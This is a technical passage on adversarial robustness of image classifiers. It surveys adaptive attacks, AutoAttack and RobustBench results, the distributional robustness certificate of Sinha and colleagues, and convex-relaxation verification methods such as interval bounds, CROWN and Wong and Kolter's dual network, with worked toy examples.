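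The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test for gradient masking. They argue that it isn't sufficient because it doesn't capture every case.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and got around all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness over a baseline model.

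Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they evaluated, but this doesn't estimate how often defences fail, because they chose each one to illustrate a distinct idea. They did report on every defence they had initially selected, so they didn't leave out any they failed to break. They also contacted the researchers who had proposed the defences, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

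The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Often the original evaluation reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without accounting for what the new defence changed. Sometimes the attack maximised a loss that didn't track misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Several papers combined a new defence with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone. The new component had weakened the attack used in training, so the network wasn't trained on the adversarial examples it needed. The 30% for thermometer encoding is an example.

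Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This makes it difficult to compare dozens of networks, because the result for each will depend on how much effort and skill somebody put into attacking it.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in the same year as a partial answer. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. They recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

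The first attack is **APGD-CE**, a version of PGD that maximizes the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step, and its loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of the attack's strength. APGD starts with a step of 2ε to explore the allowed set. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point found so far.

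The second, **APGD-DLR**, is the same search with a different loss, which Croce and Hein designed to be immune to the scaling trick above. Write z_y for the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores. The difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes towards one wrong class at a time, for nine classes. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only the nine highest-scoring of the 999 on ImageNet.

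**FAB**, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and moves towards it. It uses gradients of the scores, so it still works when the probabilities are large. The last attack, **Square Attack**, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the scores, so masking the gradients doesn't affect it directly.

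Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why testing with one attack isn't enough. All figures are accuracies in per cent at a radius of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
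| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

APGD-CE barely lowers the second network's accuracy, but APGD-DLR causes it to misclassify every image. The third network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps when the input changes slightly. FAB finds no adversarial examples for this network, while random search does better than any of the gradient methods. On the fourth network, random search is the weakest of the four attacks.

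Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. For the one exception, its figure was within 0.03 points of the reported result, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD. They also tested nine randomised defences, averaging gradients over repeated runs, and got lower accuracies than reported for all nine.

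These results show that a fixed set of attacks catches most of the mistakes people had been making, but they don't refute the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and addresses the remaining mistakes by restricting which networks can enter. A network must generally have nonzero gradients, must give the same output each time for a given input, and may not run an optimisation loop inside its prediction. These conditions exclude most of the ways of masking gradients that Athalye and colleagues found. The leaderboard also accepts results from outside adaptive attacks and, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), shows the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure for each of more than 120 models.

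### One network under successive attacks

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has had more scrutiny than most. They reported 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD and invited others to attack it. According to *cifar10 challenge*, the page for that contest, they kept the weights secret at first, released them in December 2017, and then opened a leaderboard for attackers with full access. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues got no further than 47%. AutoAttack reached 44.04% in 2020, and RobustBench listed the same figure late that year. (Croce and Hein give a clean accuracy of 87.14%, where the original paper has 87.3%, so the weights may not be identical.)

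The estimate fell by about two points in three years. The MNIST network from the same paper did equally well: its accuracy fell from 89.3% under the strongest original attack to 88.50% under AutoAttack. Random search accounted for nearly all of the difference. The network's challenge page, *mnist challenge*, accepted new attacks until May 2022. Over the same period, other defences lost 30 points or more.

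### Network size, data and robust overfitting

Better training has since changed reported accuracy under attack much more than better attacks did. In May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench's list of downloadable models, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues. A modified network of the same architecture was second at 73.10% under attack, and no model in this category was newer than 2024. An ordinarily trained network on the same list had 0.00% accuracy under attack and 94.78% on unaltered images.

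Evaluations on ImageNet usually use a perturbation radius of 4/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at this radius and measured 27.6% accuracy, compared with 63.4% on unaltered images.

Part of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from larger networks. The architectures are wide residual networks. WideResNet-94-16, for example, has 94 layers at 16 times a basic width, or about 366 million parameters. The table pairs networks from the same paper, with parameter counts calculated from the architectures. The networks in a pair may also differ in the amount of training data or the length of training.

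| Extra training images | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 184 million: 56.82% | 267 million: 57.14% | 0.6 points |
| Additional images (2020) | 36 million: 62.76% | 267 million: 65.87% | 1.1 points |
| Generated images (2021) | 36 million: 63.38% | 267 million: 66.10% | 0.9 points |
| Images from better generators (2023) | 36 million: 67.31% | 267 million: 70.69% | 1.2 points |
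| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 79 million: 71.59% | 366 million: 73.71% | 1.0 points |

With extra data, doubling the network adds about one percentage point. Two networks per row are hardly enough to establish that this rate would hold. If it did, going from 73.71% to 80% by increasing size alone would take between six and seven doublings, or more than 30 billion parameters to classify small images into ten classes.

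Data has made more difference. The 267-million-parameter network appears in the first four rows, and its accuracy rises from 57.14% to 70.69% as the extra images change. The number of images does not explain all of the improvement. The 2021 network's label indicates 100 million generated images. Its 2023 successor used 50 million, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on the website of Nicholas Carlini (a co-author of two of the attack papers above). The successor still scored 4.6 points higher, which its paper attributes to better diffusion models, the programs that generate the images.

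Extra images probably help so much because adversarial training overfits badly. In robust overfitting, the loss under attack on the training images keeps falling while accuracy under attack on test images peaks and then declines. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues already had a very large gap between training and test images under PGD. Saving the weights from the peak avoids the later decline but leaves most of the gap. A large network can apparently memorise the training images together with the small cubes around them, and new images make that harder.

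All these percentages also have sampling error. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the margin for a figure near 74% is about ±0.9 points. The ImageNet result above used 1,000 images, so its margin is nearly ±3 points.

### How much a failed attack is worth

One reason to trust these figures is that attacks seem to have lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks as far as they can. Attackers have had the weights of the Mądry network since 2017, and breaking it would have made a well-received paper. The three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack use different losses or objectives but agree to within half a point on this network. For five entries on the 2020 leaderboard, the original authors had run slightly stronger attacks, and these lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points more than AutoAttack did.

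A proven lower limit on a network's robust accuracy also provides a direct check on an attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and its accuracy under attack was 93.96%, so at most 0.64% of the test images can have an adversarial example that AutoAttack missed.

All of this evidence is about known attacks, however, and the 44% floor might only reflect a limit of gradient search. Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use gradients, leaves the Mądry network at 53.10% accuracy, so it gives no independent support for the 44%. The MNIST network is a special case because its training made proofs easy, and a network that is easy to bound may also be easy to attack. Nobody has checked attack results against proofs for the networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 list.

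No one has counted the failed attacks, since people rarely publish an attack that didn't work. Only a handful of networks have had years of public scrutiny. The best networks of 2024 have been public for less time and have probably received less attention. Researchers also choose between designs by their AutoAttack scores, which tends to inflate the winners' scores, just as reusing a test set does. RobustBench invites outside attacks partly for this reason.

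Judging by past evaluations, another gradient attack is unlikely to cut the measured robust accuracy of a network defended only by adversarial training by 30 points, though a drop of a few points would not be surprising. Losses that large have occurred with defences that interfered with the search for adversarial examples, which adversarial training with a strong attack does not seem to do. Past evaluations provide much less evidence about fundamentally different kinds of search, because there have been few of them. When a new defence has been tested only with its developers' own attacks, past experience suggests assuming that the reported robust accuracy is too high.

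The threat model also limits the claim. Under heavy simulated fog, three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in a RobustBench demonstration scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, while an ordinary network scored 74.4%. These results don't contradict the three networks' leaderboard results, because fog changes pixel values by far more than 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims, and their model claim states the accuracy, the norm, the radius and the attacker's access. Such a claim covers every attacker within those limits, so an attack can refute it but cannot prove it. A report of what an attack did establish must also name the attacks and their budget, to show how thorough the search was. The budget shouldn't become a limit on the attacker, because a network is no more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. For example,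 AutoAttack, with 100 iterations per gradient-based run and 5,000 Square Attack queries per image, left the Mądry network correct on 44.04% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network's true robust accuracy on those images is therefore at most 44.04%.

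## A distributional certificate for smooth networks and small perturbations

A gradient attack normally gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaces the attacker's fixed radius with a penalty on distance. If the network is smooth and the penalty is large enough, the attacker's objective has a single peak that gradient steps can reach, and the height of that peak gives a proven upper bound on the loss. Training is much like PGD training but comes with a guarantee. The guarantee applies to an average loss and is useful only for small perturbations.

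### An attacker with an average budget

An example z is an image with its label, and ℓ(θ; z) is the loss on it. Examples come from a distribution P0. The function c(z, z0) measures how much the attacker changes an example by moving it from z0 to z, and is typically the squared Euclidean distance between the images. It is infinite if the label changes, so the attacker changes only the image. The Wasserstein distance between P0 and another distribution P is the lowest average value of c over all ways of turning one into the other by moving examples. The threat model is the ball of all distributions P within distance ρ of P0, and the defender wants a low average loss under the worst P in the ball.

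The attacker can spread this budget unevenly. If the cost is squared distance and ρ = r², the attacker can move every image by r, or move 1% of the images by 10r and leave the rest alone. An attacker with a fixed radius of r can't move any image by 10r.

Searching over distributions looks harder than searching around one image, but it reduces to the same kind of search. For a price γ ≥ 0, define the surrogate loss

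φγ(θ; z0) = sup over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z0) ].

This is the highest loss the attacker can achieve from z0 after subtracting γ per unit of cost. It follows that ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φγ(θ; z0) + γc(z, z0) for every z. If the attacker moves the examples at an average cost of at most ρ, averaging both sides gives

(average loss under P) ≤ γρ + E[φγ(θ; Z)],

where E is the average over P0. This bound holds for every P in the ball and every price. A duality theorem adds that, for continuous ℓ and c, the lowest value of the right-hand side over all γ equals the worst-case average loss, so the best price loses nothing. Sinha and colleagues fix γ before training and minimise the average of φγ. They can then compute which budget that price corresponds to for the trained network.

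### Why the search has one peak

The loss must be smooth in the input, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved (L is a number here, not the loss). A Taylor expansion then limits how far the loss can rise above its tangent:

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ∇ℓ(z) · (z′ − z) + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

Take c(z, z0) = ½‖z − z0‖². This cost exceeds its own tangent by exactly ½‖z′ − z‖². Writing f(z) = ℓ(z) − γc(z, z0) for the attacker's objective, we get

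f(z′) ≤ f(z) + ∇f(z) · (z′ − z) − ((γ − L)/2)‖z′ − z‖².

If γ is greater than L, the last term is negative and f is strongly concave. If the gradient of f is zero at some point, then by the inequality every other point has a lower value, so this point is the only maximum. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to it, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

The penalty makes the inner maximisation strongly concave, so it has the exact, unique maximiser z* that Danskin's theorem needs to give a gradient. The gradient of φγ with respect to the weights is therefore the gradient of the loss at z*. Wang and colleagues had to assume strong concavity for the fixed-radius problem.

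The training procedure of Sinha and colleagues starts at a training image, takes 15 gradient ascent steps on f, and updates the weights using the point it reaches. The penalty replaces the projection step in PGD. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU units, because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 and no penalty γ is large enough to offset the jump. For example, let ℓ(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z| and z0 = 0. The attacker's objective |z| − γz²/2 has two equal peaks, at 1/γ and −1/γ, however large γ is. In general, finding the highest peak for a ReLU network is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units (ELUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace a negative value z with eᶻ − 1, so that the slope has no jump.

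### An example in one dimension

Let the loss be sin z, with z0 = 0 and c = ½z². The slope, cos z, changes by at most the distance moved, so L = 1. With γ = 2, the attacker maximises sin z − z². The derivative cos z − 2z is zero at z* ≈ 0.450, which gives φ ≈ 0.435 − 0.203 = 0.232.

This move uses a budget of ρ = ½ × 0.450² ≈ 0.101. At that budget, the bound γρ + φ is 0.203 + 0.232 = 0.435. This equals sin z*, the loss the attacker can achieve by moving from 0 to z*, so the bound is tight.

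The bound also holds at other budgets, but it is loose if γ stays the same. At ρ = 0.5, enough to move from 0 to 1, the bound is 1.232, although the sine never exceeds 1 and the true worst case is sin 1 ≈ 0.841. A tight bound there would need γ ≈ 0.54, which is below L. The smallest γ that guarantees concavity is 1, which gives a tight bound for a move of 0.739.

When γ is below L, the search can fail and make the certificate false. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and z0 = −π/2, where the sine has its minimum of −1. The gradient is zero at z0, so a search that starts there never moves and returns φ = −1. The true φ is −0.58, which the attacker reaches by moving 1.90 away. That move requires a budget of ρ ≈ 1.80. At that budget, the computed bound is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, but the attacker can reach a loss of 0.32. PGD failed in the same way on the flat quarter of the two-unit ReLU network.

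For large γ, φγ is approximately ℓ + ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2γ), with the gradient taken at z0. Training on φγ therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on large input gradients. In the first example above, this approximation gives 0.25 instead of 0.232.

### Convergence with an approximate search

Let F(θ) = E[φγ(θ; Z)] be the training objective, and suppose that each inner search ends within ε of the maximum of f. After enough updates T, with a suitable constant step size, Sinha and colleagues prove that

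average of E‖∇F‖² over training ≤ 4σ√(KΔ/T) + 4B²ε/(γ − L).

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient, K is the smoothness constant of F in the weights, and Δ is how far F starts above its lowest value. B limits how fast the loss gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input moves. (The constants come from an extended version by Sinha and colleagues. The original has a 2 in the last term, because its proof drops a factor of two when converting ε into a distance.)

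The first term shrinks as training continues, at the usual rate for non-convex problems. The second term, which comes from error in the inner search, doesn't shrink with more updates. If B = 1, γ − L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the squared gradient never falls below 0.04. Both terms grow as γ approaches L, since K also contains a term divided by γ − L. More robustness therefore means a weaker guarantee for the same amount of training. As in Wang and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee is only that the weights get near a stationary point.

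### From the surrogate to a certificate

The bound γρ + E[φγ] averages over the whole data distribution, but in practice we have only n training images. For a bounded loss, Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

(worst-case average loss at budget ρ) ≤ γρ + (average of φγ over the training images) + εₙ(t).

The bound holds for all weights, budgets and penalties at once. The statistical term εₙ(t) depends on how many different functions the network can represent, and is of order √(d/n) for d weights. With a million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4, ignoring constants. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the bound would be useless.

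Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical term may be too large for security-critical uses. They point out that the dual bound applies to any distribution, including a fixed set of test images, which needs no statistical term. For those images, γρ plus the average of φγ bounds the worst-case average loss within the budget. It also bounds the average of the images' individual worst-case losses when the attacker has a budget of ρ for each image.

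The same inequality holds for a single image. If γρ + φγ is below log 2 for that image, no change with transport cost at most ρ can make the prediction wrong, which is a certificate in the usual sense. Sinha and colleagues report average losses and don't convert them into certified accuracies. By the log 2 argument, a bound on the average loss also limits the error rate under the worst distribution in the ball, but it doesn't identify which examples the network gets wrong.

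All of these bounds need the true φγ, but a search that stops early underestimates it. Strong concavity limits the shortfall to ‖∇f‖²/(2(γ − L)), with the gradient taken at the stopping point. In the sine example, stopping at z = 0.4 gives 0.229 with a shortfall of at most 0.007, so 0.237 is a safe upper bound on φ. PGD with a fixed radius on a ReLU network has no comparable bound on the shortfall.

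### Experiments

Sinha and colleagues first trained networks with hidden layers of four and two units to separate points near the centre of a plane from points further out. With γ = 2, the ELU network learned an evenly rounded boundary that was further from the inner class than the boundaries from ordinary or FGSM training. The ReLU network's boundary was lopsided. The certificate was almost tight near the budget achieved in training.

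Their image experiments used MNIST and a small convolutional network with ELUs. They set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. For comparison, they trained other networks with FGSM and PGD in the ℓ2 norm, choosing the radius so that ε² equalled the average squared ℓ2 size of the changes their method made. All the networks had at least 99% clean accuracy. Under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the network trained with the penalty made fewer errors than the others.

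The advantage was much smaller when they halved γ, which allows larger changes in training. They also compared their network with networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The results were about equal when the training changes were small, but with larger changes the penalty method did better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks, and worse against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm.

These comparisons rely on 15-step gradient attacks, so they share the weaknesses of other attack evaluations. ELUs make zero gradients less likely, but that doesn't show that the attacks found the worst perturbations.

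The MNIST certificate isn't quite a proof either. In Sinha and colleagues' plot, it lies above the worst-case test loss they computed, but they left out the statistical term. They also report that the inner problem was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images, and for less than 90% after they halved γ. Cross-entropy can be very large on a single image, so underestimating φγ on a few images could make the average bound false. The check they suggest, computing second derivatives at each training image, is approximate because the curvature may be greater at other points the search could reach.

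Their last experiment applied the idea to reinforcement learning, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. During training, an adversary shifted each next state towards a lower reward and paid a penalty for the distance. They then changed the physics and measured how many steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 400:

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
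| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The gains are large, but the learner stored its values in a table with 30 angles and 15 angular speeds, so the experiment provides little evidence about large networks. It did not include PGD training as a comparison, because the appropriate radius would have changed with the learner's behaviour.

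### How large a change the guarantee covers

The curvature of the loss limits how large a perturbation the certificate can be tight for. At the maximizer z* of the penalized loss, the gradients of the loss and the penalty balance, so ‖z* − z0‖ = ‖∇ℓ(z*)‖/γ. Since γ must exceed the curvature bound L, this distance is less than G/L, where G is the largest gradient norm of the loss. If training makes G small, the certificate is tight only at small distances unless L is also small.

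The true L of a deep network is hard to compute. One can bound it by combining bounds for the separate layers, but these often multiply, and the result can be far too large. A bound that is 100 times too large raises the penalty needed for the guarantee by the same factor and shrinks the distance covered to a hundredth. In their extended version, Sinha and colleagues set out to provide concrete smoothness bounds for neural networks and larger classification experiments.

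The ℓ∞ norm causes a separate problem. If a change moves one pixel by 0.1, also moving a second pixel by 0.05 doesn't alter the largest change. A penalty on the squared ℓ∞ norm therefore doesn't curve downwards in that direction and can't cancel the curvature of the loss. Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic search for this norm, but it lacks the convergence guarantee. Converting the ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞ shrinks the radius by a factor of 28 on MNIST.

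Sinha and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at ICLR 2018. According to Packt Hub's *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Applying Principled Adversarial Training*, which summarizes the paper and its reviews, the reviewers gave it an average score of 9, but there were objections that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that it lacked comparisons with proper baselines. The claim of robustness with "essentially no" overhead depends on the loss being smooth and the changes being small. Sinha and colleagues say that the method becomes "another heuristic" for large changes.

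### Adding noise to make ReLU networks smooth

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to ReLU networks by adding Gaussian noise to the input and averaging the loss over the noise. If the original loss lies between 0 and M and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged loss is smooth with L = 2M/σ² for any architecture. A large enough penalty on the perturbation therefore makes the inner problem strongly concave, with no need to analyze the layers. The algorithm takes PGD steps on a loss averaged over several noise draws. With finitely many draws, a ReLU network's averaged loss still has kinks, so the guarantee strictly applies only to the exact average.

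This general L is also restrictive. The gradient of the averaged loss can't exceed about 0.4M/σ, so G/L is at most 0.2σ. With σ = 0.5, a penalty guaranteed to be large enough gives a tight bound only for changes of Euclidean length below 0.1.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, at any budget ρ, the worst-case loss with noise is no higher than the worst-case loss without it. They take this as evidence that smoothed classifiers are more robust, but their budget counts the noise as well as the attack. The noisy distributions are therefore a subset of those available to the original attacker, so their worst case can't be higher. For CIFAR-10 images and σ = 0.25, the noise alone has an average squared length of 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. A budget well below that allows practically no attack, so the theorem doesn't compare the two classifiers against attackers who can make equally large changes.

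Yang and colleagues also argue that a certificate for a single input shows only that the prediction stays the same, even if it is wrong, whereas a distributional loss also reflects accuracy. Certified accuracy already accounts for this, because it counts only correctly classified inputs. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they report better robustness than earlier adversarial training and smoothing methods. They emphasise the improvement in accuracy under attack, not in certified accuracy.

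## How convex relaxations prove a bound

Convex relaxations work on unmodified ReLU networks, for a fixed perturbation radius. The distributional certificate of Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, excludes ReLU units and is tight only for small perturbations.

A convex relaxation replaces R, the set of score vectors that the network produces from allowed inputs, with a larger set C that contains R. If the correct class has the highest score at every point of C, it also does at every point of R, so no allowed change to the input alters the prediction. The proof is sound no matter how much larger C is.

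Verifiers usually build C one layer at a time, starting from the input cube. At each layer, they pass the whole current set through the layer and enclose the result in a new set. If the current set contains every value the layer can receive, the new set contains every value it can output. By induction, the last set contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the cube.

In the two-unit network from the first section, the bound depends on the shape used to enclose the hidden units' possible values. The input is any point of the square [−1, 1]², and the hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The wrong class scores s = h1 + h2, and the correct class scores a constant c. The possible pairs (h1, h2) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where s is at most 2. The first section's bound of 4 comes from enclosing this triangle in the square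 from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Cutting off the square's corner at (2, 2) along the line h1 + h2 = 3 gives a tighter enclosure and lowers the bound to 3.

These bounds are loose even though the reachable set in this example is already convex, so convexity isn't the cause. A linear function has the same maximum and minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, so a verifier could compute the exact smallest margin from the convex hull of the reachable outputs. But no known method computes that hull efficiently for a large network. Most practical methods relax each unit separately and lose some of the dependencies between the units' values.

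### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. An affine layer computes z = Wx + b. If the inputs x lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r, the outputs lie in intervals with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, gives the same rule in terms of endpoints. The upper bound on a unit combines the upper end of every input that has a positive weight with the lower end of every input that has a negative weight, and the lower bound does the opposite. Half the sum of the two bounds is the centre, and half their difference is the radius. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so we can simply apply it to both ends of the interval.

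In the toy network, each input has centre 0 and radius 1. Both weights in each hidden unit have size 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 have centre 0 and radius 2. The ReLU maps the interval [−2, 2] to [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. Adding the two units gives s a centre of 2 and a radius of 2, so s is at most 4.

Each of these steps is exact for its input intervals, but slack arises because the intervals don't capture that h1 and h2 depend on the same two inputs. This would happen even without ReLUs. The sum (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) equals 2x1, which is at most 2, but IBP again gives an upper bound of 4. Tsay notes that the error grows from layer to layer because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. If a unit has 100 inputs of equal radius and weights of ±0.1, its output interval has ten times that radius.

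An easy way to avoid some of the slack in the last layer is to subtract the two classes' weights first and bound the margin directly. For example, if the correct class gives a hidden unit weight 5 and the wrong class gives it weight 4, the unit has weight 1 in the margin. Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting the bounds treats the unit as if it had weight 9.

### Linear bounds passed backwards

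CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, keep linear formulas instead of intervals and put in numbers only at the end. To find an upper bound on a score or on a difference of scores, they proceed as follows:

1. Write the quantity as a linear function of the last hidden layer's units.
2. Replace each ReLU with a straight line in its input z. Use a line above the ReLU if the unit has a positive coefficient, and a line below it if the coefficient is negative.
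3. Substitute the affine formula for each z. The result is a linear function of the previous hidden layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. The largest value of a·x + b in a cube of radius ε around x⁰ is a·x⁰ + b + ε‖a‖₁.

The lines in step 2 depend on bounds ℓ ≤ z ≤ u for the unit's input z. If ℓ ≥ 0, the unit is always active and both lines are z. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always inactive and both lines are 0. Tsay calls both kinds of unit stable. A unit is unstable if ℓ < 0 < u. The line above an unstable ReLU is the chord from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), which is u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). The line below can be αz for any α from 0 to 1, since αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative.

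In the toy network ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the chord is z/2 + 1. Using it for both units gives

s ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound improves on IBP because x2 cancels before we take the worst case over the inputs.

The choice of α matters when a coefficient is negative. Suppose we want a lower bound on s, as we would if s were the score of the correct class. The true minimum is 0. The method gives 0 with α = 0 for both units, −1 with α = ½, and −2 with α = 1. All three bounds are valid, but the last two are worse than IBP's bound of 0. A verifier can compute both kinds of bound and keep the better one, because the reachable values satisfy both.

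Step 2 also needs the bounds ℓ and u for every hidden unit. The full versions of CROWN and DeepPoly compute these by running the same backward procedure from each hidden unit. CROWN-IBP instead uses IBP for the hidden units and runs the backward procedure only from the output. In the toy network, both approaches give the same bounds because IBP is exact for the first layer.

### The triangle relaxation

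The chord above an unstable ReLU and the lines 0 and z below it enclose a triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between ℓ and u. Its area is u|ℓ|/2, and the triangle shrinks to a line segment as the unit becomes stable.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use this relaxation for every unstable unit. They attribute it to an earlier verifier, which used it as one step of an exact search. The relaxation makes all the conditions linear: the input lies in the cube, each affine layer is an equation, and each unstable unit satisfies three inequalities. Minimising the margin under these conditions is therefore a linear programme, which standard solvers can solve exactly. The image is certified if the minimum is positive for every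 wrong class.

The linear programme uses both lines below the ReLU at once, but backward substitution can use only one for each unit. With the same ℓ and u, the linear programme is therefore at least as tight as backward substitution with any choice of α. In the toy network, we need only the chords to bound s from above, so both methods give 3.

The linear programme reaches s = 3 at, for example, the input (1, 0), with h1 = h2 = 1.5. The real network has h1 = h2 = 1 and s = 2 at that input. If c is 2.5, the linear programme's minimum margin is −0.5, but the true margin at that input is 0.5. A failure to certify is therefore not evidence of an adversarial example, but the linear programme's solution provides an input to try.

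Relaxing an exact formulation gives the same linear programme. Tsay models a ReLU using a switch a that is either 0 or 1 and four conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a) and h ≤ ua. Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the pairs (z, h) that satisfy the conditions form exactly the triangle. In the solution above, both switches equal 0.75. Exact verifiers recover the precision lost by allowing such fractional values by branching on the switches, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

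### Wong and Kolter's dual network

The linear programme has a variable for every unit in the network and must be solved once for each wrong class. Wong and Kolter considered this intractable with ordinary solvers, so they used duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, whose value at any feasible point is at most the minimum of the original. Any feasible dual point therefore gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Unlike a gradient attack, a dual search that stops early still gives a true bound, though a looser one.

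They showed that a network very similar to backpropagation generates feasible dual points. It starts at the output with −1 for the correct class and +1 for the wrong class. At each affine layer it multiplies by the transposed weights, as backpropagation does. At each hidden unit it does one of the following:

- If the unit is always inactive, it sets the value to zero.
- If the unit is always active, it leaves the value unchanged.
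- If the unit is unstable, it multiplies a positive value by u/(u − ℓ) and a negative value by any α from 0 to 1.

Write ν for the values after this step, ν_in for the values that arrive at the input, and b for the biases of each layer. The bound is then

margin ≥ −Σ ν · b − ν_in · x − ε‖ν_in‖₁ + Σ ℓ · max(ν, 0),

where the first sum runs over the layers and the last over the unstable units. The first two terms involve the biases and the unaltered image. The third is the most that an attacker can gain at the input. The fourth is negative, because ℓ is, and accounts for the gap between the chord and the ReLU.

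In the toy network, we can treat c as a bias. The value 1 arrives at both hidden units, and multiplying it by 2/4 leaves ½ at each. Multiplying by the transposed first-layer weights then gives ν_in = (1, 0). The bias term is c and the image term is 0. The attacker's perturbation subtracts 1 and the two chords subtract 1 each, so the margin is at least c − 3.

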